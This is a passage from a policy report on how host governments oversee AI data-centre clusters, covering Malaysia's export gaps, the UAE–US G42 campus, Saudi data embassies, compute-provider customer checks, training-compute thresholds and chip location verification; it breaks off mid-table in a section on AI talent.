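On 18 November Johari said that Malaysia was asking Washington to explain the new licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties. He promised to notify all 117 approved projects once the government had official details, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The rule took effect the next day, so operators had to comply before their government could tell them exactly what it required.

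Anwar told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in the country by American companies go only to the United States, The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports. He said Malaysia would not let that condition bind investors from China or elsewhere, and that Chinese companies must remain free to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets.

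Anwar's answer didn't say whether Malaysia would help enforce the American rule, beyond what the ministry had already asked of operators. He was mostly talking about chips made in Malaysian factories, while the rule covers chips that go into data centres and who uses them there. A Chinese company could be welcome to build a chip factory in Malaysia and still need an American licence to rent 1,000 American chips in Johor.

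### Which gaps could Malaysia have closed?

Malaysia had practical reasons for an open system. "Ours is a trading nation; we welcome investments," Anwar said on 13 November. According to Mustaffa, the United States was the country's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore contributed around RM38 billion each. Malaysia would lose a lot by excluding either the Americans or the Chinese. If it adopted the American export rules, it would have to follow every later change without a vote on it. The weapons test in its own law at least rests on a United Nations obligation that applies to everyone.

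But these reasons justify some of the gaps better than others. The table separates gaps in Malaysia's laws from gaps in what the government knew, and shows where the government had a choice.

| Gap | Type | Could Malaysia close it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The export notice depends on a suspected link to weapons | Law | Probably, with a clearer permit rule |
| No permit or advance notice for imported AI chips | Law, by choice | Yes |
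| No duty on data centres to disclose end users | Law, by choice | Yes, for operators in Malaysia |
| Purchase records held by Nvidia and server makers | Information | Only partly, by questioning the importer |
| Evidence held by Singapore and the United States | Information | No |
| Unclear policy on serving companies under American restrictions | Political choice | Yes |

The lack of a register of imported AI chips would have been the easiest gap for Malaysia to close. Importers already fill in customs forms, and adding the number of chips, their serial numbers and their location would take little extra work. Keeping a register wouldn't require Malaysia to refuse anyone or take a side between Washington and Beijing. With a register, inspectors could have begun checking for missing chips as soon as the American complaint arrived in 2025.

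Requiring data centres to disclose their end users would be a harder decision. If about half of the capacity serves the Chinese market, many customers might worry that Malaysia would pass their names to the US government, and some would leave. Malaysia could reduce that risk by keeping the records confidential and releasing them only for specific investigations. It would still have to decide what to do if it found a customer restricted under US law but not Malaysian law.

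## Who oversees the American-backed clusters in the Gulf?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) negotiated with the US government over who would use its AI chips before they arrived, whereas Malaysia's officials started asking who used theirs only after delivery. The UAE's negotiations were part of a deal for one of the largest planned AI sites outside the United States, and the US and UAE governments therefore share oversight of it. But some of the people responsible for oversight on the Emirati side also own and finance the cluster.

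### The campus and the companies behind it

In a government-to-government compute agreement, one government lets its companies supply chips and the other usually offers investment and promises about security in return. The United States and the UAE announced theirs on 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile campus with 5 GW of AI data centres, using nuclear, solar and gas power. In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

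The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that will cost about $30 billion. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) names G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as the companies behind the project. G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

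| Party | Part in the campus | Main means of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government | Host | Land, power, permits and its own trade controls |
| G42 | Leads the project; its subsidiary Khazna builds the data centres and another, Core42, sells cloud services | Its own security and customer checks |
| OpenAI and Oracle | Operate Stargate UAE | Control over their customers' access |
| US government | Decides who may receive the chips | Export rules, and an export control officer in the UAE |

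So far, the companies have built a small part of the campus. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna announced in December 2026 that it had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW and was starting to test the equipment. That is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the whole campus. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reports that the company is also about to hand over a separate 100 MW site in Ajman, another emirate. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

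### Who may use the chips, and who checks

The 2025 announcement reserves the computing for the big American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers". The two governments also promised to strengthen know-your-customer rules, which require operators to find out and record who their customers are. The host government thus accepted in principle that it should care who uses the chips. Few of the siting and electricity rules in other countries mention users.

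Three arrangements are supposed to put this into practice. The first dates from April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, after G42 had removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. A binding agreement backed by both governments gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). An audit by Microsoft would be better than none, but it wouldn't be independent, because Microsoft is an investor in G42.

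G42 also has its own technical and legal controls, the Regulated Technology Environment. G42 says they are approved under US Commerce Department guidelines and govern the use of the chips Washington has allowed the company to buy.

The third and most unusual arrangement is a "common operating picture", a shared monitoring system. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build this "unprecedented" system so that American policymakers could confirm that nobody was using its clusters in breach of US export rules. It isn't clear how much of the system exists. In April, G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). On 1 July the UAE's commercial attaché wrote in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI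 Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026) that American partners get continuous, verifiable visibility over the chips. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the system a pilot.

Neither government has published the details that would let an outsider judge these arrangements.

| Subject | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Users | American cloud companies and approved providers | How a provider gets approval, and who the end users are |
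| Security | G42 has a control system that it says meets US guidelines | The standards it has to meet and any test results |
| Audits | Microsoft has audit rights over G42 | What it has audited and what it found |
| Reporting to Washington | G42 agreed to a shared monitoring system | What officials can see, how often, and what would count as a breach |
| Licence conditions | They included "rigorous security and reporting requirements" | The conditions themselves |

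Some of this secrecy is ordinary, because US law generally keeps export licence applications confidential and a full description of a site's security would help an attacker. But publishing the criteria for approving a cloud provider, or the number of audits in a year, would help an attacker very little. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the know-your-customer promise has led to any refusals.

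### The July 2026 upgrade

Until July 2026, American suppliers needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, and approvals came slowly. In October 2025, after Washington reportedly left G42 out of the first approvals, the company told Semafor that it had the protocols to house and own the chips safely (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). The following month, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. That was enough for about 100 MW in each country, which is half the capacity of Stargate UAE's first stage. The partnership allows for up to 500,000 chips a year, according to TNW.

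On 10 July 2026 BIS, the US export control agency, moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a favoured category that includes many long-standing American allies. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can now receive advanced AI chips there without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
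- G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Everyone else in the country still needs a licence. A company can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide. BIS intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor. Washington can therefore control which organisations are exempt.

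G42's place on the list is temporary. If G42 and Core42 haven't "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply again. The rule doesn't define this phrase. Setting up a new American parent company might satisfy a test based on incorporation, while a test based on control would require selling most of the shares. In September, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by TNW, G42's executives were holding exploratory talks about bringing in an American majority shareholder or creating a new vehicle in the United States, but had made no final decision.

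Either option could give the US government jurisdiction over G42 based on the company's nationality, in addition to US influence over the chips. The UAE would keep its authority over its own territory, but its best-known AI company would also have to obey American law at its Emirati sites. Few host governments have had to choose so directly between owning the operator and keeping its chip supply.

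### Did Washington give up too much?

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy make the most detailed criticism in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Washington had used export licences to impose its security conditions, including limits on remote use by Chinese companies. Once G42 no longer needed licences, those conditions stopped applying to its new purchases. The critics argue that the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, which could also make it harder to protect AI models there from theft. They add that the UAE seems to have made no new security commitments in return and offered no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia.

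Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, answered such criticism on 19 July, saying that he expected the upgrade to make AI more secure and that some of the commentary was inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). At a business event, he stressed the need for a "verified" control regime that covers export controls, cybersecurity and the physical security of sites (U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*). The UAE can also cite BIS, which described the country as a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade.

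Al Kaissi is right that verification matters more than a licence. A licence condition does little if nobody checks it, and a good monitoring system could reveal a forbidden customer within hours. But his answer depends on monitoring that outsiders can't examine and that may still be a pilot. The critics have their own policy goals, but their claim about the licences doesn't depend on those goals.

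Part of the gap has since closed. Since November, American controls on particular uses and users have included the rule on remote access, and the July rule doesn't override them. Under the November rule, G42 apparently couldn't rent even 1% of its 35,000 approved chips to a Chinese developer without a licence. But that rule doesn't replace the lost reporting, and the July rule doesn't require G42 to file monthly reports like those from American-owned sites in Malaysia.

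### When the host is also the owner

Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42 and advises the president on national security. He also spoke for the UAE in the 2025 announcement as chairman of the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which makes AI policy in Abu Dhabi. In March 2024 the council launched MGX, with G42 and the state investment fund Mubadala as founding partners, according to UAE Embassy (2024). Mubadala has also invested in G42.

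OpenAI, which will help run Stargate UAE, does business with several of these institutions. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* on agreements with the emirate's government, sovereign investors and energy companies. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Abu Dhabi could therefore be OpenAI's host, business partner, customer and shareholder at once.

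This concentration of roles makes decisions faster. Khazna finished the first two buildings less than 19 months after the groundbreaking, during a war. In Northern Virginia, a developer may have to win a county vote, survive a lawsuit and then wait years for power. In Abu Dhabi, the same small group can provide the land and money, direct the builder, and negotiate with Washington. It could also promise to remove Chinese equipment and ensure that the company did so, which Malaysia's government couldn't have done for a private company such as Speedmatrix.

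The drawback is that no official with real independence seems to be responsible for finding problems. If an Emirati inspector discovered that G42 had let a forbidden customer use 2,000 chips, the inspector would have to report a company that the national security adviser chairs, and the report could endanger chip supplies for the country's flagship project. It is also hard to imagine a court blocking the Abu Dhabi campus the way a Virginia court cancelled the Digital Gateway's rezoning.

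There is no public evidence that the UAE has ignored a breach at a G42 site. G42 also has a strong reason to behave, since Washington could end its access to chips. That threat substitutes for a domestic regulator on the questions Washington cares about, mainly China and technology theft. It does not protect an Emirati resident worried about how a government agency uses the cluster, or a foreign company that suspects officials of reading its data.

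The American government, which oversees the UAE's cluster from outside, also has conflicts of interest. The United States gains from investment by the UAE, which has pledged $1.4 trillion, and the president's family has had business with the cluster's owner. Before the chip approvals, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture. When Democrats raised the purchase at the February hearing, Helberg rejected the suggestion that it had influenced the chip decisions, and nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

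The UAE could make oversight more independent without selling G42. It could give a separate agency the power to inspect G42's sites, protect the agency's head from dismissal, and publish a summary of each audit. The UAE and the United States could also appoint an auditor that neither government owns or invests in.

### Attacks and the new design

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, gave the host government the more urgent job of protecting data centres from attack. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate UAE site and a warning that it was a potential target. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed.

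The UAE is changing its plans, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. The first phase will go ahead at the original site with extra protection, but the remaining capacity will probably go to several locations around the country. Officials have considered putting some data centres underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The design may also include missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Reuters couldn't establish how close the new plan was to completion. G42 said work was going ahead as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

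Other Emirati companies have reached the same conclusion. The head of Aleria, an AI company that had considered building a single centre, told The National, "Now we have to distribute it, especially for security reasons" (*UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*, 2026).

Spreading a cluster across several sites is expensive if the others must be able to replace any site that fails. Five equal sites would need 250 MW each, or 1,250 MW in total, to keep 1,000 MW of computing running after losing one. At Stargate UAE's price of about $30 billion per gigawatt, the spare 250 MW would cost around $7.5 billion. With only two sites, each would need the full 1,000 MW. Such backup is most useful for running finished models. A developer training a large model could save copies elsewhere, but would need another site with enough free chips to continue.

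Even modest war costs could change where companies build. Leber and colleagues assume a six-month delay, a 10% rise in non-IT construction costs, and annual insurance costing 0.5% of the investment. Under those assumptions, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States. Before the war, the Carnegie Endowment's model gave the UAE a narrow lead.

A company can pay for concrete and backup generators, but it generally can't run its own missile defences, so the host government has to provide part of the protection. Investment treaties often promise foreign investors "full protection and security", which tribunals have usually treated as a duty to take reasonable care, not a guarantee. By that standard, a host isn't necessarily at fault if a drone gets through. The host's choice of site is easier to question. Stargate UAE, for example, is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which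 hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran during the war. The base may bring better air defences, but it also makes the area a target.

Protecting a cluster can also make it harder to oversee. Outsiders can't easily estimate the size of an underground site from satellite pictures. Splitting a cluster across sites gives inspectors more places to visit, and the host has a good reason to keep the addresses secret. If the UAE builds this way, the shared monitoring system will matter more, because few people outside the two governments and the companies will have another way to check the sites.

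### Data embassies and Saudi Arabia's draft law

The UAE has kept its legal authority over the campus but shares oversight. Saudi Arabia has considered giving up some authority by law through data embassies, where another country's law applies to the data or computing inside. Estonia set up the first data embassy in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement, to hold backup copies of important government records. Luxembourg's officials can't enter the Estonian part of the data centre without Estonia's permission.

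In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's technology regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would extend this idea to companies and their customers. The draft has three categories.

| Category | Who would use it | Whose law would apply to the content | How it would be set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Hub | A foreign government, for its own data and services | That government's | An agreement between the two governments |
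| Extended Hub | An operator and its customers | That of the foreign country in the agreement | An agreement between the governments, and another with the operator |
| Virtual Hub | Customers of a service provider in Saudi Arabia | That of a foreign state on a Saudi-approved list | Saudi approval of the state, without a separate treaty for each site |

The public consultation ended in May 2025, and the law still appears to be a draft. No site can rely on it until the government adopts it, and a Private or Extended Hub would also need a treaty.

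The host gives up the most in a Private Hub. Saudi Arabia could still control the land, the grid connection and building safety, but its police couldn't simply demand the foreign government's files, and the treaty might keep them out of the building. In a Virtual Hub, the provider would remain an ordinary company in Saudi Arabia, but a foreign court could issue orders about its customers' content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce them. A host can use this arrangement to attract customers who want its cheap power but don't trust its courts.

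Suppose a German hospital group rented AI computing in a Saudi Virtual Hub from an American cloud company, with Germany as the approved state. German law would apply to the patients' records, and a German court could order the company to delete them. But the US government could still use the CLOUD Act to demand the records from the company's head office, because Saudi Arabia can't give away another country's authority. American export rules would also apply to the chips.

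It is also unclear who would notice misuse. German regulators would have legal authority over the content but no inspectors in Riyadh, and the Saudi inspectors nearby would have little right to look. Unless the agreement gave one country the power to inspect and required the other to help, the provider might be the only party that knew what was running. If missiles threatened the site, the hospital group would still depend on Saudi Arabia's air defences.

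## Can a host government know what is being computed, and for whom?

The monitoring system in the UAE and the investigation in Malaysia were both attempts to get information that companies hold. A host government can estimate from outside how much computing a cluster could do. It needs the operator's records to learn who rents the chips, and it usually needs the user's cooperation to learn what the chips are used for.

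### Who can see what

| Who is looking | What they can see | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| People outside the site | Buildings, cooling equipment, declared chip imports and, for the utility, power draw | Half-empty halls, spare equipment, false customs forms |
| The company that rents out the chips | Account and payment details, number and type of chips, hours of use, traffic between servers | Shell companies, work split among several accounts |
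| The user | The code, the data, the model and its purpose | Very little, but the user may lie to others about it |

Even the number of chips in a data centre is hard to find in public sources. Richardson and colleagues found that most of the 775 data centre projects they studied hadn't published a chip count.

The company that rents out the chips knows much more, though it can be surer of how much computing a customer used than of who the customer is. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what these companies collect, using their privacy policies and conversations with staff. Customers can fake much of what they say about themselves, including names and billing addresses. But they can hardly alter the record of how many chips they rented and for how long, because the company measures this itself to bill them.

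A data centre's landlord may not have records of who uses the chips. If a tenant installs its own servers and rents out the chips, as Speedmatrix did in Malaysia, only the tenant has the customer accounts. A reporting duty that applies only to the landlord would not identify those customers.

### Telling training from other work

A provider can often guess what a customer is doing without reading its code. Training a large model tends to keep thousands of linked chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, with regular traffic between servers and little to the internet, while serving a finished model to the public produces a constant flow of questions and answers. In interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that companies like theirs often already collect such data on chip use and network traffic to improve their services.

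Software can help sort computing jobs by type. In one test that the paper cites, researchers used records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing system to tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Other researchers got similar results for scientific computing from power draw alone. A utility would find this harder, because its meter measures the combined power draw of every tenant at a site. The researchers in the first test ran most of the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, so accuracy could be lower in a commercial data centre.

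Even 95% accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are legally reportable training runs. If the software is wrong about 5% of each kind of job, it will correctly flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. About five in six flags would be false alarms, so someone would have to check each one before reporting it to the regulator.

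### The provider as an intermediary

Heim and colleagues propose that governments use these companies, which they call compute providers, roughly as they use banks against money laundering. The provider would keep records, verify what customers tell it and enforce the rules. It would also protect its customers' models from theft. The authors don't offer a finished policy, but the scheme would work roughly like this:

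1. The provider identifies the chip configurations it offers that are large enough to train an advanced model.
2. It checks the identity of any customer who wants one, including who ultimately owns the company. These are know-your-customer checks.
3. The customer declares what it intends to do, such as train one large model or several small ones.
4. The provider records the chips and hours used, estimates the total computing and compares it with the declaration.
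5. If the two don't match, the provider asks for an explanation and, if necessary, reports the customer to the regulator.
6. The regulator investigates. The provider can slow the job, stop it or close the account.

Most of this needs no new technology, because providers already bill by the hour and cut off customers who don't pay. Finer details, such as which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a safety test, are harder to check. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers couldn't check them without reading the customer's code or data, which their contracts generally forbid.

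Customers could also divide a job among several providers so that no single provider sees a reportable amount of computing. Banks have the same problem with people who split a large deposit into small ones. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record the rate of computing as well as the total, since a customer with enough chips for a reportable run may be doing part of one. Providers would still have to share information with each other or report to a common authority to connect the parts.

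Oversight through providers is weakest when a provider is its own biggest customer. Google and Meta train models on chips they own, and SpaceXAI both owns and uses Colossus 2. A company has little reason to report itself. Heim and colleagues recommend outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for providers. For many of the largest clusters, a government can't rely on the provider to do the checking and needs its own inspectors.

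### What governments have adopted since

The US government had started to build such a scheme when the paper came out in March 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and total power of any cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second, if its internal network was fast enough. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s, or 40,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

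In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify every foreign customer and report large training runs. An advisory committee on telecommunications security had already criticised the idea as ineffective against cyberattacks and bad for privacy and competition. The department appears never to have issued a final rule.

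California nearly adopted a version that covered domestic customers too. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the operator of a large cluster to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no such requirement.

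Export controls are now the closest thing to know-your-customer rules. Because the American rule of November 2026 restricts large rentals by Chinese companies, suppliers and operators have to find out who their customers are. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing for restricted customers separate from the rest, which would also make that computing easier to count. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), legal guidance from June, had already told exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners wherever the customers operate. But a company can satisfy the November rule by establishing that a customer isn't Chinese or otherwise restricted, without asking what the customer is computing.

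One American programme gave host governments a possible role. Dating from October 2024, it allowed approved data centres to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export license exception expanded*, approval required a review by four US departments and could include assurances from the host government, on-site inspections and regular reports. A host that gave such an assurance would have had good reason to ask for the reports too.

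### Who has to report, and to whom

Other laws cover AI developers or electricity use. The table sets them beside the American rules.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Threshold | Does the host learn who uses a cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US know-your-customer proposal (not adopted) | Cloud companies | US Commerce Department | All foreign customers for identity checks; very large training runs for reports | Only if the host is the United States |
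| US remote-access rule | Suppliers, owners and operators, through licence applications | US Commerce Department | Above 12,000,000 TPP for restricted companies | No |
| EU AI Act | Developer | European Commission | 10^25 operations in training | No |
| EU energy reporting | Data centre owner or operator | National authorities and an EU database | 500 kilowatts of IT power | No |
| California SB 53 | Developer | The public and the state's emergency office | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | No |
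| New York RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | Developer | The public and a state office | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | No |

The EU AI Act is the broadest of the laws on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also document the computing and energy used, but the Act doesn't specifically require the name of the data centre. If a company trained such a model in Johor and sold it in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission, but the Malaysian government might not find out.

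The laws in California and New York likewise require the developer to publish its safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. South Korea's law, which took effect in January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. KEIA's *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* reports that enforcement of the South Korean law will begin in phases from 2027.

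EU energy reporting applies to the site, and its threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI cluster. Every year, the owner or operator reports installed power, energy and water use, data traffic, waste heat and renewable supply. It must say whether it leases space to other companies, but it doesn't have to name them. In North America, NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid, proposed registering large computing sites. According to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026), the August version has separate registrations for owners and operators. Registration would at least give officials a contact, though NERC's concern is grid stability.

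None of these laws stops a host from adding its own. A government could require the company that rents out the chips to keep a list of everyone using more than a set amount of compute. Malaysia has not done this. The list would be short because few customers rent thousands of chips, and the company already has most of the entries in its billing system.

### What could a cluster train in 90 days?

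A host that knows only a site's power can still estimate whether it could train a model above these thresholds. The calculation multiplies four numbers:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

A cluster with 100 MW of IT power holds about 55,000 chips, at 130 kilowatts per rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Each chip can perform up to 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Training rarely gets near that peak, because chips wait for data and for each other, so 40% of it is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, the cluster would perform about 4.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), which is more than four times California's threshold and 43 times the EU's.

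The same method gives these results for other clusters:

| Cluster | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s, just above the US remote-access threshold | 2.3 × 10^24 | About 13 months | More than 10 years |
| 10,000 Blackwell chips, about 18 MW | 7.8 × 10^25 | 12 days | 116 days |
| 55,000 Blackwell chips, about 100 MW | 4.3 × 10^26 | 2 days | 21 days |
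| Stargate Abilene, about a million H100-equivalents | 3.1 × 10^27 | 7 hours | 3 days |

The second row is about the size of the space Speedmatrix leased in Malaysia, so a single tenant there could have exceeded the EU threshold in under two weeks.

These results depend on the share of peak performance the chips achieve, which an outsider can't measure. Even at 10%, though, the 100 MW cluster would perform just over 10^26 operations in 90 days. Published estimates also need checking. Heim and colleagues write that reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s at 34% of their peak, but by this formula that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26, and 38,000 would be enough.

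The estimate is an upper limit on what the site could compute. A 100 MW cluster could also be used for those 90 days to answer users' questions or to train 50 small models, none of which would cross a threshold. Any AI site above about 23 MW could reach 10^26 operations in that time, so the calculation doesn't help a host with many large sites decide which to inspect. To choose between them, the host needs to know how many chips each customer has and for how long.

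The American remote-access rule doesn't measure time either. Its threshold is a rate, so a company that rents 800 H100s for a day crosses it just like one that rents them for a year. The KEIA paper, by the export control specialist ChangHee Kim, proposes a "compute quota" instead, which would limit an organisation's total computing over a given period. By this measure, 100 chips running for six months count about 90 times as much as the same chips running for two days. A quota would fit the risk from training better, but someone would have to track each customer's total use across every provider, whereas an inspector can check a number of chips on the spot.

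### Checking where a chip is

Chip location verification checks only whether a chip is still in the country where its buyer said it would be. In the version engineers discuss most, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay in a chip's reply limits how far away the chip can be. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal had 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It could be in Johor but not in China, whose nearest point, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in air, which raises the limit to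 1,500 km and still rules out Hainan.

An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer unless someone has copied the key out of the chip. A slow reply proves very little. A chip in Johor with a congested connection might take 40 milliseconds to reply, which is also enough time for a reply from Shanghai at fibre speed. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be in China, broken or switched off.

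The method also can't show who is using the chip, because renting it to someone in Shanghai doesn't change the delay. Location checks would have helped Malaysia look for missing chips but not for Chinese customers.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the bill: inspections, statements by companies and signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't comment. Reuters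 reported in December 2025 that the company had built optional software that could use delays in a chip's messages to indicate which country it was in, so the association's technical objection looks weak.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", and "periodic" audits would be enough. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes this version in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, and objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice, since an operator who knows the date can move equipment beforehand. A company that had sold its chips could also borrow some for the audit, unless the auditor checked serial numbers.

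AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report of 8 December, says the House has added the measure to its annual defence bill and Congress is on track to pass it within days. The original bill would require exporters to report diverted chips to the Commerce Department, not the host government.

### Confidentiality, surveillance and customers who leave

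AI developers have good reasons to keep their use of computing secret. A rival who knew that a company had just started using 50,000 chips could guess when its next model would appear. Heim and colleagues suggest limiting the reporting duty to very large customers and leaving detailed records with the provider, which would release them only for an investigation. Otherwise, the government would receive totals without customer names. Such totals are useful for planning, but Malaysia couldn't have used them to find out who was renting from Speedmatrix, so a host needs at least the power to demand a customer's name quickly.

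One technical answer is confidential computing, in which a chip runs a job in a protected area that even the data centre's owner can't read. The chip can then sign a statement about the job, such as how much computing it used, without revealing the code or data. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested it in commercial use for this purpose. Confidential computing could also make oversight harder, because a customer who uses the protected area but refuses to provide a statement hides more from the operator than an ordinary customer does. A host government would therefore have to require the statement for large rentals.

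Some customers will worry more about the government than about rivals. Heim and colleagues point to a Chinese law that requires companies to help the intelligence services, and to American orders in 2022 for access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. A host could use a list of tenants to favour a national company or to find out what a foreign ministry is doing. The risk is greatest where the officials who would hold the list also have a stake in an operator, as in Abu Dhabi. Requiring a court order for anything beyond customers' names and the amount of computing they use would help, but only where courts are independent.

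Heim and colleagues offer another solution for allied countries, in which American providers would report each customer to the customer's home government. This might reassure a French company that doesn't want the US government to have its records, but it would not help the host government. If the company rented chips in Brazil, only the French government would get the report.

The last objection is that customers will move to places where they have to disclose less. Training jobs are easy to move, and some governments may advertise their lack of rules, as Ireland attracted companies with low taxes. The paper proposes a club of countries with common standards, whose members would get easier access to advanced chips. The model is the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. The paper acknowledges that the club could hurt American chip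 companies and would work only while the United States and its allies lead in chips.

The United States already puts pressure on hosts through chip exports, but without common standards. Hosts in the same region could set their own. If Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all required the same basic customer records, a tenant in Johor couldn't avoid the rule by moving to Batam or Bangkok.

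## How do governments oversee AI talent concentrated in a region?

A host government can learn from a customer list who rents the chips, but the people who decide what to run on them usually work elsewhere. A researcher can start a training job from another state or country. Governments that want to influence AI through people therefore use different powers, such as work visas, security checks, rules on sharing technology and, in some countries, limits on travel. National governments hold almost all of these powers, so a county that can refuse a data centre still cannot decide who gets a visa.

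### Do researchers work near the clusters?

Governments mostly don't oversee AI talent concentrated in a region. CBRE, a property services company, counts nearly 99,000 workers with AI skills in the San Francisco Bay Area and nearly 68,000 in and around New York. Together with Seattle and Washington, D.C., these areas have 37% of all AI jobs in the United States. None of the five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks is near any of these four areas.

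Stanford HAI counts a narrower group, people whose research, data or models show that they work on AI. It found 220,520 of these "authors and inventors" in the United States in 2025 and about 3,090 in the UAE, or 1.4% of the US total.

| Place | AI talent | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Nearly 99,000 AI-skilled workers | None of the five largest AI data centres |
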